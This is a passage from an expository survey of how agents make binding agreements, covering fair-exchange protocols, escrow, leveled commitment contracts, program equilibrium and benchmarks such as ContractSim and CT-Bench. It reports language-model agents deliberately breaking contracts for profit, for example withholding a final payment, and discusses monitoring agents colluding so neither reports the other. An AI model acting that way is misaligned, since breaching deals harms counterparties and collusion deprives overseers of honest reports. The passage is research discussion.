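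Eberhardt and Habiba also found that sharing records has limited benefit. Competing hotels must not see one another's prices, so each hotel can read only its own exchange with the airline, and the shared record gives it no more information than ordinary signed messages would. The record might help an auditor who joins the airline later and wants to know why it chose those hotels, but Eberhardt and Habiba have not yet compared it with well-kept separate logs.

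### Who judges disputed evidence

Suppose Ben says he left the guitar on Ana's porch on Friday, and Ana says it was never there. If both sign their statements, the signatures prove who made each claim but not which is true. A monitor can apply its rules only after somebody decides whether Ben's delivery belongs in the log.

Nguyen and colleagues leave this decision to the creditor. This arrangement works in a team with a common goal, but between strangers it would let Ana keep the guitar and still accuse Ben of a breach. If the debtor decided instead, Ben could report deliveries he never made. Wang and colleagues rely on the firms' own systems and on sources the parties have approved, such as an inspection service. For Ana and Ben, such a source could be a courier who records the handover. In Talea, each firm runs its own gateway, and Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that a firm could use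 it to sign false statements. A marketplace could also act as judge, as in Singh's account of commitments, but it would need access to evidence and the authority to make both sides accept its ruling.

The parties should also agree on what happens when there is no evidence either way. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing record of delivery counts against Ben, so he has a reason to get a receipt. If he has promised not to lend the bicycle, a missing record counts in his favor, and Ana has to find evidence that he lent it. In Wang and colleagues' design, the question stays open until evidence arrives, and a language model is not allowed to guess the answer. This avoids false accusations, but a debtor can gain time by withholding evidence unless the contract sets a deadline for providing it.

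Even if everyone agrees on what happened, they may disagree about who is to blame. Some contracts excuse a late delivery after a road closure, while others treat it as a breach. Long chains of delegation can also make it hard to find the mistake that caused the failure. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 use their monitoring method on logs of failed team projects. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers, it scored 66 for identifying the agent at fault, 24 for identifying the error, and 15 for getting both right together. It did better than the other models they compared, but was far too unreliable to decide which agent should pay for the damage.

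## Making agreements binding, from escrow to contracts between learning agents

A monitor can establish on Friday night that Ben has kept both the bicycle and the guitar, but this does not get Ana either one. Whoever performs first takes this risk. To make the agreement binding, somebody or something has to prevent a breach or penalize it.

### Why a fair swap needs a third party

Suppose Ana and Ben want to swap digital items, such as a signed electronic check for an airline ticket. The swap is fair if both get what they expect or neither gets anything.

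Ana and Ben cannot guarantee this just by sending each other messages. At the start neither can use the other's item, and at the end both can. Each message gives new information only to its recipient, so one of them, say Ben, is able to use the other's item first. He can then stop, leaving Ana without his. Agreeing to send both items at the same moment does not help, because Ben can hold his back until hers arrives.

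Two agents could swap their goods in small pieces, so that neither is ever more than one piece ahead. This works for a long video, because part of it is worth having. But a digital signature is useless until it is nearly complete, and at that point the agent with the faster computer may be able to work out the rest and stop sending its own pieces.

A trusted third party makes the problem easy. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities simultaneously. The third party collects both identity cards and then forwards them. It also has to check what it collects, because otherwise Ben could submit a worthless file and receive Ana's real one.

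A third party that handles every trade adds cost and delay. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner therefore designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging signatures, which calls on the third party only if a player cheats or crashes. A simplified version has four steps:

1. Ana sends Ben her signature in a sealed form that only the third party can open, with a proof that the right signature is inside.
2. Ben sends Ana his signature in the same form.
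3. Ana sends her actual signature.
4. Ben sends his.

If Ben stops after step 3, Ana takes his sealed signature to the third party, which opens it. If Ana stops after step 2, Ben can have hers opened, but he must give the third party his own signature for her. If Ben never answers step 1, Ana can ask the third party to cancel, and it will then refuse to open either seal. If Ben has already had her signature opened, she receives his instead. Each can therefore end the exchange fairly without the other's cooperation.

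A player who waits before calling the third party still gives the opponent an advantage in any fair, optimistic protocol that lets players force a timely end, as Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*. After step 1, Ben can complete the deal or stay silent until Ana cancels it. If they are trading shares, he can watch the market before deciding.

### What a smart contract can enforce

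The third party can open a sealed signature but cannot produce a physical good such as Ben's guitar, so for physical goods it needs to hold something of value in advance, which is called escrow. A smart contract can provide escrow automatically. It can swap, in a single step, two tokens it already holds, as in the design for MuAC, and release money at a deadline.

Suppose Ben deposits 6 in a smart contract before Ana delivers the bicycle. If he hands over the guitar by Friday, the contract pays Ana the 3 he owes her and returns the other 3. If he does not, it pays her all 6. Keeping both items would leave him with 9 − 6 = 3, while handing over the guitar leaves him with 7 − 3 = 4, so he does better by handing it over. But he needs to have 6 available and cannot use it all week.

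The contract also needs a report of whether Ana received the guitar, because the handover happens outside the blockchain. Like a monitor, it cannot safely rely on either agent's word, and using a courier's report means trusting a third party. Another design takes deposits from both agents and destroys the deposits unless both agents confirm the trade. Ana then gains nothing by denying that she received the guitar, but she can demand an extra payment in exchange for confirming.

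A smart contract cannot seize anything it does not hold, and it carries out the designer's mistakes as faithfully as everything else.

### Letting an agent buy its way out

A deposit large enough to prevent every breach also holds an agent to a deal that has become wasteful. In the original Contract Net, a manager could cancel a task even after the contractor had done part of it. This caused no conflict because the computers shared a goal, but a self-interested contractor would want compensation.

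*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes leveled commitment contracts, which specify what each agent has to do, the price, and a penalty for each agent. Either agent can withdraw for any reason by paying its penalty to the other.

The agents could instead list the future events that would change their obligations. But they may not foresee them all, and there are soon too many combinations to list. If only one agent observes an event, that agent may also lie about it. With a leveled commitment, nobody has to prove that the event happened.

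In an example based on theirs, a shop needs a parcel delivered and a courier has room for one job. Before delivery day, another courier will offer the shop a price between 0 and 100, and another customer will offer the courier between 0 and 110. All prices within each range are equally likely. Without a contract, the shop expects to pay 50 and the courier expects to earn 55, so no price for a fully binding contract suits both.

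Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the shop and 20 for the courier. The courier has to decide first, and each knows only its own outside offer. If the courier stays, the shop will withdraw when it can pay less than 52.5 − 30 = 22.5 elsewhere, which has a probability of 0.225. A courier with an outside offer of b gets b − 20 by withdrawing. By staying it expects

0.225(b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

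because if the shop withdraws, the courier collects 30 and takes the outside offer. Withdrawing is better if b is above 87.

| Outcome | Probability | Shop's average cost | Courier's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier withdraws | 0.21 | 30.0 | 78.5 |
| Shop withdraws | 0.18 | 41.3 | 73.5 |
| Neither withdraws | 0.61 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 45.8 | 61.7 |

With penalties included, the shop expects to pay 4.2 less than it would without a contract, and the courier expects to earn 6.7 more. Both gain because each can still take an unusually good outside offer, and the penalty gives the other part of the benefit.

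The agents sometimes stay in a contract when both would be better off if one withdrew. A courier with an outside offer of 80 would get 60 by withdrawing, but it expects about 65 by staying, because the shop might withdraw first and pay the penalty of 30. If the shop's own outside offer is 25, it stays too, and pays the courier 52.5. Had the courier withdrawn, it would have earned 60 and the shop would have paid only 5.

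Despite such strategic waiting, Sandholm and Lesser prove that a leveled contract can improve on a fully binding one for both agents under fairly mild conditions. For example, this holds if the courier's possible offers have an upper limit and the shop might find a price below what the courier expects to earn elsewhere. They prove this by setting the shop's penalty equal to the courier's expected loss if the shop leaves. The shop then leaves only if it saves more than the penalty, and it can share the saving by paying a slightly higher contract price.

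Someone must still collect the penalties. A smart contract could hold them as deposits, but if an agent neither withdraws from the agreement nor carries it out, the parties will again dispute whether the parcel arrived.

### Contracts that change what agents want to do

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can achieve joint gains when their interests only partly align. Researchers in the field treat commitment as a core capability, because agents that understand each other perfectly may still fail to cooperate if neither can rely on the other's promises.

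The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Ana and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Ana's payoff comes first.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs if a defector pays the other 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Ana cooperates, Ben defects | 0, 5 | 3, 2 |
| Ana defects, Ben cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

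In the original game, Ana does better by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Ben, so both defect and get 1 each. Under the payment rule, Ana gets 3 if she cooperates, whatever Ben does. If she defects, she gets 2 when he cooperates and 1 when he defects. Cooperation is now the dominant choice for both, and any payment above 2 would have this effect.

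The rule has to bind both agents. If only Ben promises to pay 3 when he defects, his best response is to cooperate, but Ana still does better by defecting, so he gets 0 and she gets 5. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore often require every agent to accept a contract before it takes effect.

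*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) adds such contracts to Markov games whose players learn by trial and error. In a Markov game, the current state and the agents' actions determine the rewards and the chances of each next state. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what happens. If all the others accept, the transfers happen automatically. If any agent rejects the contract, they play the original game.

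The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game achieves the highest possible total reward. It assumes that the agents can observe everything relevant in the game, and that the available contracts can make any departure from the best joint plan unprofitable and can divide the gains between the agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben gets 1 if he rejects Ana's contract, so he accepts any contract that gives him more. Ana can propose that a defector pays 3 and that Ben pays her 1.9 for taking part. Both then cooperate, leaving her with 4.9 and him with 1.1. She has no reason to propose a contract with a total payoff below 6, because Ben would still need more than 1 and less would remain for her.

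The agents therefore waste nothing, but the proposer takes almost all the gains. A designer who wants a more equal division has to change who may propose or which contracts are available. Full observability is also a demanding assumption. For agents that see only part of what happens, Haupt and colleagues prove only that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward.

Learning agents may also fail to find the equilibrium. At first they act badly under any contract, so an agent may learn to reject a good contract before learning how to benefit from it. The training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), therefore has two stages. The agents first practice under many different contracts to learn how to act under each, then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

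*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of this work, describes three simulations:

- Traffic: an ambulance has to get past ordinary cars, and can pay them to hold back.
- Pollution: food grows only if somebody cleans a shared river, and the agents pay whoever does the cleaning.
- Common resource: apples grow back more slowly where few remain, and an agent that picks them there compensates the others.

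In all three, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents that learned separately without them. However, the researchers had decided which behavior each contract would reward or penalize, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. The experiments therefore do not show that agents could work out for themselves what to pay for.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and told them to maximize their own points. Each agent proposed a contract, and the agents voted on which to consider. On a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates), the average payoff was 0.07 without contracts and 0.80 with them. It was 0.70 when agents could instead let a mediator choose their moves, and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partners.

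Individual models' scores varied widely around these averages. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Contracts do not guarantee cooperation in this setup. An agent that expects the others to reject a contract gains nothing by accepting it, so everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium.

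### Commitment through readable code

Contracts need something to enforce the payments. Software agents can instead commit themselves by letting others read their code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 formalization of this idea, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

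One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ana and Ben both submit it, they get 3 each. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program defects and he gets at most 1. This arrangement is fragile because even an extra blank line in Ben's copy would make Ana's program defect.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a more tolerant program called DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than a set limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

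DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove that a given statement is true whenever it is provable, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the statement is true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that such a proof exists when the limit is large enough. The axiom of contractual implication resolves circular promises in a similar way.

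Changing the default from defection to cooperation makes a program exploitable. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by proving that DupocBot always defects against CupodBot, which cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

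All this assumes that players run the code they show. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players do not randomize, the equilibria lead only to equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Two firms whose agents rely on each other's code may therefore need an outsider to certify which code is running.

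Searching for proofs about large programs is also impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which infer what an opponent's code will do without proving it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well models can predict a program's behavior. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Predictions this accurate can inform a decision, but they are much weaker than a proof.

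Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other for ten rounds, with the payoffs of Ana and Ben's dilemma. The model could then read the opposing program and rewrite its own, and this process repeated for ten generations. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first generation. Later they relied more on simple rules such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

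In simulations where more successful types of agent spread, agents told to cooperate honestly could form a stable population, but so could agents told to deceive. In a second game, about collecting coins, agents told only to maximize their payoff displaced both. The programs could respond to past moves, so repetition may explain their cooperation better than readable code does.

### Threats and collusion

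The ability to commit also makes threats more credible. Rubinstein's analysis excluded Ben's threat to refuse anything below 90% of the computing time, because carrying it out would hurt him. If Ben hands the decision to a program that he can't change, and Ana sees the program before she decides, she knows it will refuse anything less than 90%.

The same tactic works in the prisoner's dilemma. Ben's program might cooperate 60% of the time if Ana's cooperates, and always defect otherwise. Ana then gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average by cooperating, more than the 1 she gets by defecting. Ben gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average if she cooperates. Program equilibria can support unequal outcomes like this one as well as fair ones. Each player therefore has a reason to commit first, but if both commit to such demands at once, they may end up with 1 each.

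A designer can respond by enforcing only commitments that every affected agent has accepted. In Haupt and colleagues' game, an agent that rejects a contract plays the original game, so nobody can use the contract itself to punish a refusal. But this does not protect Ana if Ben can threaten her outside the contract, for instance by saying he will damage her bicycle unless she signs. She could commit to never giving in to threats, so that Ben would gain nothing by making them. But if he doubted her commitment, he might carry out the threat, and both would lose.

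Consent does not protect outsiders either. Two sellers' agents could agree that whichever cuts its price must pay the other, and customers would then pay more. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about AI agents meant to check one another's work. If each can gain by reporting the other, reporting counts as defection, and mutual cooperation means that neither reports anything.

In their simulations with small libraries of programs, greater transparency generally increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much evolving populations reached. A designer who wants agents to trade might therefore let them read each other's code, while one who relies on agents to report each other has reason to limit what they can learn about each other. That may be difficult if both agents run the same model, since each can consider what it would do in the other's place.

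A marketplace can also refuse to enforce harmful agreements, much as courts refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts. This removes the payments that keep agents to such an agreement, but agents can still bind themselves by reading each other's code.

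## Contracts in ordinary language and whether AI agents keep them

Ana and Ben could also write their agreement in ordinary sentences: "We swap the bicycle and the guitar, and Ben adds 3 by Friday. The bicycle will be in good condition. If one of us is ill, we'll find another day, and if anything else comes up, we'll sort it out fairly." Agents built on language models can read and write such terms, so they can make agreements that earlier negotiating programs could not express.

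### What ordinary language adds and what it costs

The sentence about illness is a contingency clause, a term that applies only if a stated event happens. A designer could express it in Cupid, but would first have to define the messages that report an illness and set a new date. "In good condition" is a vague standard that covers rust, worn brakes and a bent wheel without listing them. "Sort it out fairly" covers events that neither party has thought of.

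However, these terms have no fixed meaning to check against. If the tires are worn but usable, Ana may honestly believe she has kept her promise while Ben honestly believes she has not. A monitor cannot settle the matter from a log of deliveries, and a model checker cannot search for runs that violate a term with no exact definition. Even a term that looks precise can be ambiguous, since "by the weekend" might mean Friday night or Sunday night. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes the meaning of words as a major source of fragility in legal communication.

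### Why contracts leave things out

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the parties get for every action in every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) why real contracts are usually incomplete. In their example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

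Some gaps are accidental, because people cannot foresee everything, but others are deliberate. A clause about a rare event may not be worth negotiating, and a clause is little use if no court could verify the facts it depends on. The parties may also prefer to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a judge decide. A vague standard like "good condition" leaves the decision to someone who will be able to see the bicycle. A party may also avoid a subject for strategic reasons. For example, Ana may not ask what happens if the frame turns out to be cracked, because the question would make Ben wonder whether it is cracked.

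When something unforeseen happens, the parties have to bargain again. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains the economist Oliver Hart's point that control then matters, because the owner of an asset bargains from a stronger position. If the guitar's neck breaks on Thursday, Ben still has both the guitar and the bicycle, so Ana has little to bargain with.

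Law and custom fill many of the remaining gaps. A court may excuse the seller after a hurricane even if the contract does not mention storms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts depend on such implied terms, and that AI designers need to find ways for their systems to consider them too.

### A catering contract as a test

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents ContractSim, which tests whether language models can negotiate a contract that runs for several weeks and whether they then perform one. In Project Deal, people, not their agents, exchanged the goods, so the agents had no chance to break a deal.

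In the main version of ContractSim, a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer, who makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The customer can pay in each odd week from 1 to 11, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in each even week. They have up to 50 rounds to negotiate prices, weekly quantities and a payment schedule, and they can add other terms in ordinary language. After they agree, they can no longer communicate.

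Six environments differ in how much the customer values the dishes, how much cash the caterer starts with, and how unpredictable its supplies are. In the two most uncertain environments, only the caterer knows that ingredient prices change from round to round, that up to half of an order may fail to arrive, and that leftovers may spoil.

A separate language model translates each contract into a constraint on what the two agents do together. A pair of strategies complies with the contract if

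P(the agents satisfy the constraint) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the acceptable risk of failure. Sajja and colleagues set ε to 0.05, so a compliant plan has to succeed at least 95% of the time.

Two contracts with the same price can differ in whether anyone can reliably keep them. Suppose a caterer with no cash of its own promises two soups for $12, and each soup needs one tomato. Tomatoes cost $2 or $3 with equal probability. If the caterer orders four, at least two will arrive, but if it orders three, there is a 1/3 chance that only one will arrive. If the customer pays $10 in advance and $2 afterwards, the caterer can afford four tomatoes at the lower price but only three at the higher one. Its chance of success is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 83%, so no compliant plan exists. If the customer pays all $12 in advance, the caterer can always afford four and is certain to succeed.

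The language models' results are compared with those of three programmed players:

- The complier chooses the most profitable plan that keeps the contract, assuming that the other agent keeps it too.
- The exploiter chooses the most profitable plan against a complier, whatever the contract requires. In ContractSim, it never pays or never delivers.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other agent break it, and then stops performing.

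Sajja and colleagues value a contract at what each side can expect to earn if both are conditional compliers.

### What the models negotiated

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated in all nine pairings of customer and caterer, three times in each environment. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Of these contracts, 84.9% benefited both sides, while the rest left at least one side worse off than with no agreement. Only 77.4% met the 95% reliability standard.

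Most of the bad contracts came from the two most uncertain environments. In the other four, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two most uncertain, seven of the nine pairings did so when the customer valued the dishes highly, but only three did when the customer valued them less.

In the last environment, the customer values one pizza, one pasta and one soup at $21 in total, and making them takes two units of each ingredient. To be certain of receiving two units of each, the caterer has to order four, so the first week's ingredients cost $24 on average. It can use leftovers the following week, but up to two units of each ingredient may spoil. A caterer that bases its price on only the two units it needs will agree to a price that is too low.

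A contingency clause could have helped, for example by letting the caterer deliver missing dishes a week later. The models added such clauses only when their prompts suggested it, and the clauses did little to make the contracts more reliable. In 14% to 32% of agreements, depending on the model, the caterer also ended up with a worse contract than one the customer had already offered.

A simple program that starts with high demands and concedes quickly, like the conceders of Faratin and colleagues, reached better contracts than the models, especially in the uncertain environments. But the comparison somewhat favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many outside options and plotted only the best of its reliable contracts, whereas each model pairing's result is an average of three negotiations.

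### How often the models broke contracts

To test whether agents keep contracts, separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts and gave them to agents that had not negotiated them. The agents played against the three programmed players. Of the 4,860 games, 3,240 involved a language model, and the others paired two programmed players. The table shows how often each agent was the first to break a contract with a conditional complier, which would have kept the contract if the agent had.

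| Agent | Games broken as customer | Games broken as caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 3% |

A single missed payment or delivery counts as breaking the contract. GPT-5.6-Sol, as customer, typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment. It complied in 83% of the weeks when it could, which is about the same rate as making five payments out of six. Withholding the last payment raised its average gain from trading to $166, compared with $144 for the conditional complier.

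One of the contracts shows why agents may be tempted to break an agreement in its last weeks. The caterer has to deliver two of each dish every round for a total of $180, but the customer pays $130 by week 3 and only $6 in week 11. Before the last delivery, the caterer has to buy at least $16 worth of ingredients unless it has some left over. By not delivering, it saves the $16 and loses at most $6. If it delivers, the customer can save $6 by not paying. A larger final payment would give the caterer more reason to deliver, but also give the customer more to gain by withholding the money. An escrow account could remove the customer's temptation if it had a reliable way to confirm the delivery.

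The models did not break contracts less often when the contracts were easier to keep. In the uncertain environments, the breach rate stayed roughly the same when the chance that a compliant caterer would succeed rose from 55% to 95%, and when the contracts included more contingency clauses.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or warning them that a breach might lose them future business, reduced the breach rate to between 3% and 13%. With both instructions, customers' earnings fell toward those of the conditional complier, and caterers earned substantially less than the conditional complier did. So the models' extra profit came largely from breaking contracts.

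There were no future games, so the experiment shows that a model responds to being told about repeat business, not that it can build a lasting relationship. In theory, repetition can be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben make a similar trade every month and stop forever after a breach. If Ben gets 4 from each honest trade, 9 if he keeps everything, and 2 if they don't trade, he does best to keep his word when his monthly discount factor is at least

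(9 − 4) / (9 − 2) ≈ 0.71.

Sajja and colleagues also consider agents that deal only once but can commit to a plan others can see. Such an agent has reason to commit to keeping its contracts, because nobody would knowingly deal with one that planned to take everything. This argument does not rule out small breaches at the end. A caterer that knows it will lose the last $6 of $180 may still take the job for the other $174, and once it has delivered everything, it has nothing left to withhold.

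### Code or ordinary language

In ContractSim, agents keep their promises only if they choose to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) instead tests contracts that a program enforces, and compares terms written as code with terms left in ordinary language.

Their test, CT-Bench, uses a four-by-four board of tiles. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the tile's color. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue chips, and each has two green chips for the goal. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

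On 20 of the 80 boards, neither player can finish without two chips from the other. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but can later refuse. If both keep their promises and take a shortest route, each pays six of its 16 chips and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. If Red finishes with Blue's help and then refuses to pay for Blue's two moves, Red keeps 12 chips and scores 80, while Blue may be stuck and score nothing.

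Before the game, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract about who will pay for which tiles. In the code version, a language model turns their agreement into a list of tiles and payers. Both players must approve the list, and a program then makes the payments. In the ordinary-language version, the players' conversation is the contract. Before each move, a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move. If it does, the program makes the payment.

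Six models each played against a copy of themselves. On the boards where the players needed each other, both finished in an average of 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language.

Wyse and colleagues attribute this to agents relying too much on the contract. In both versions, contracts covered an average of about 1.3 tiles per player, but each player needed help with two, so the players had to make further deals during the game. With code, they proposed 3.0 deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with ordinary language. When an agent declined to make a deal, it cited the existing contract as its reason 94% of the time with ordinary language and 74% with code.

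The same pattern appeared in another version of the game, in which players swapped chips immediately. This supports the explanation, but the experiment changed more than the form of the contract. Players using code both approved a short list in which a missing tile was easy to notice, while players using ordinary language had only a long conversation to look back on. Wyse and colleagues did not test a plain English contract that listed the tiles and needed both players' approval, which might have worked as well as code.

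The judge may also have contributed to the problem by wrongly rejecting moves, which could leave a player stuck. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves that it approved but did not report a similar check of the moves it rejected. However, contracts covered about as many tiles in both versions, so wrongful rejections were probably not common enough to explain the whole difference.

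The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows scores per player on the boards where neither player could finish alone, and how often each model broke its promises without a contract across all boards.

| Model | Promises broken | Score without contract | Score with ordinary language | Score with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
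| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 60.9 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 5.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

Qwen-3-30B benefited greatly from either kind of contract, because it could no longer break the promises the contract covered. Haiku already had the highest possible average score without a contract, so adding one could lower its score but not raise it. Enforcement therefore seems to matter most between agents that can't trust each other. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B, it scored 0 without a contract, 22.8 with a contract in ordinary language and 54.0 with one in code.

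On 40 other boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help. Code raised Blue's average score by 68% without significantly changing Red's. Another kind of contract let players promise each other part of their finishing points. In one example, Blue promised 18 points for help that required one red chip. The chip was worth 5 points to Red, so Red gained 13, while Blue could finish instead of scoring nothing. But only 10% of these boards ended with both players scoring more than they could have alone, compared with none without a contract.

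All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing what a contract leaves out. Most results also come from a single game per board. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on each board, the share of ordinary-language games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points. The advantage of code over ordinary language is probably too large to be due to chance, but how much harm ordinary language does is less certain.

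### Lack of skill or a choice

An agent may break a contract because it cannot keep it or because it prefers not to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an agent could never have kept from feasible promises that it later breaks. Both kinds of failure occur in ContractSim. The negotiators often signed contracts that even an ideal caterer could not keep reliably, which suggests they lacked skill. Customers who withheld the last payment usually did so by choice, since paying requires only that they still have the money.

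Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning and classify the first breach in each game against a conditional complier. Averaged across the three models, 94% of customers' breaches were deliberate and 6% came from misreading the contract. For caterers, 56% were deliberate, 36% came from poor planning and 9% from misreading. But 89% of Claude Opus 5's breaches as caterer were deliberate, while two thirds of Gemini's came from poor planning.

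These figures are preliminary because one model assigned each label in a single pass. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as customer, 63 had no usable reasoning to classify. Luck also affects the caterers' results. Before counting any contingency clauses, the contracts in the uncertain environments gave an ideal caterer only about a 50% to 90% chance of success, yet the conditional complier broke only 3% of all its contracts. The main experiments used one random seed, so the complier may have been unusually lucky, and some of the models' breaches may have been unavoidable.

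The same models broke far fewer contracts when told not to or when warned about future business, which is stronger evidence that they usually had a choice. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect by itself. But caterers that tried to comply earned much less than the conditional complier, so they still had trouble keeping contracts profitably.

The original prompts contained an instruction to perform the contract in the way that maximized the agent's profit or utility, but nothing about penalties, reputation or a duty to pay. An agent that withheld the last payment was following this instruction literally. A human employee with the same instruction would probably assume that the employer also wanted to obey the law and keep its customers. The prompt is itself an incomplete contract between an owner and an agent, and the agents did not infer what it left out.

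But instructions do not fully determine what a model will do. The CT-Bench prompts described every model as a selfish agent that cared only about its own score, yet Haiku broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. The wording of a task may matter too. Sajja and colleagues changed one of the catering environments into a deal for hosting AI models, keeping the rules the same but making the amounts of money 1,000 times larger. The rate at which Claude Opus 5 was the first to break a contract, averaged over both roles and all three opponents, rose from 32% to 57%, while Gemini's rate barely changed. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that keeps its contracts in one kind of business will keep them in another.

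Neither experiment tested whether agents keep vague promises. ContractSim required exact prices, quantities and payments, and its translator recognized only four kinds of fallback clause. Sajja and colleagues checked all 159 agreements by hand and found no translation errors, but the translator may be less accurate with a term like "in good condition". An agent could also break such a promise and claim to have understood it differently, and a judge would find it harder to tell a deliberate breach from a misunderstanding.
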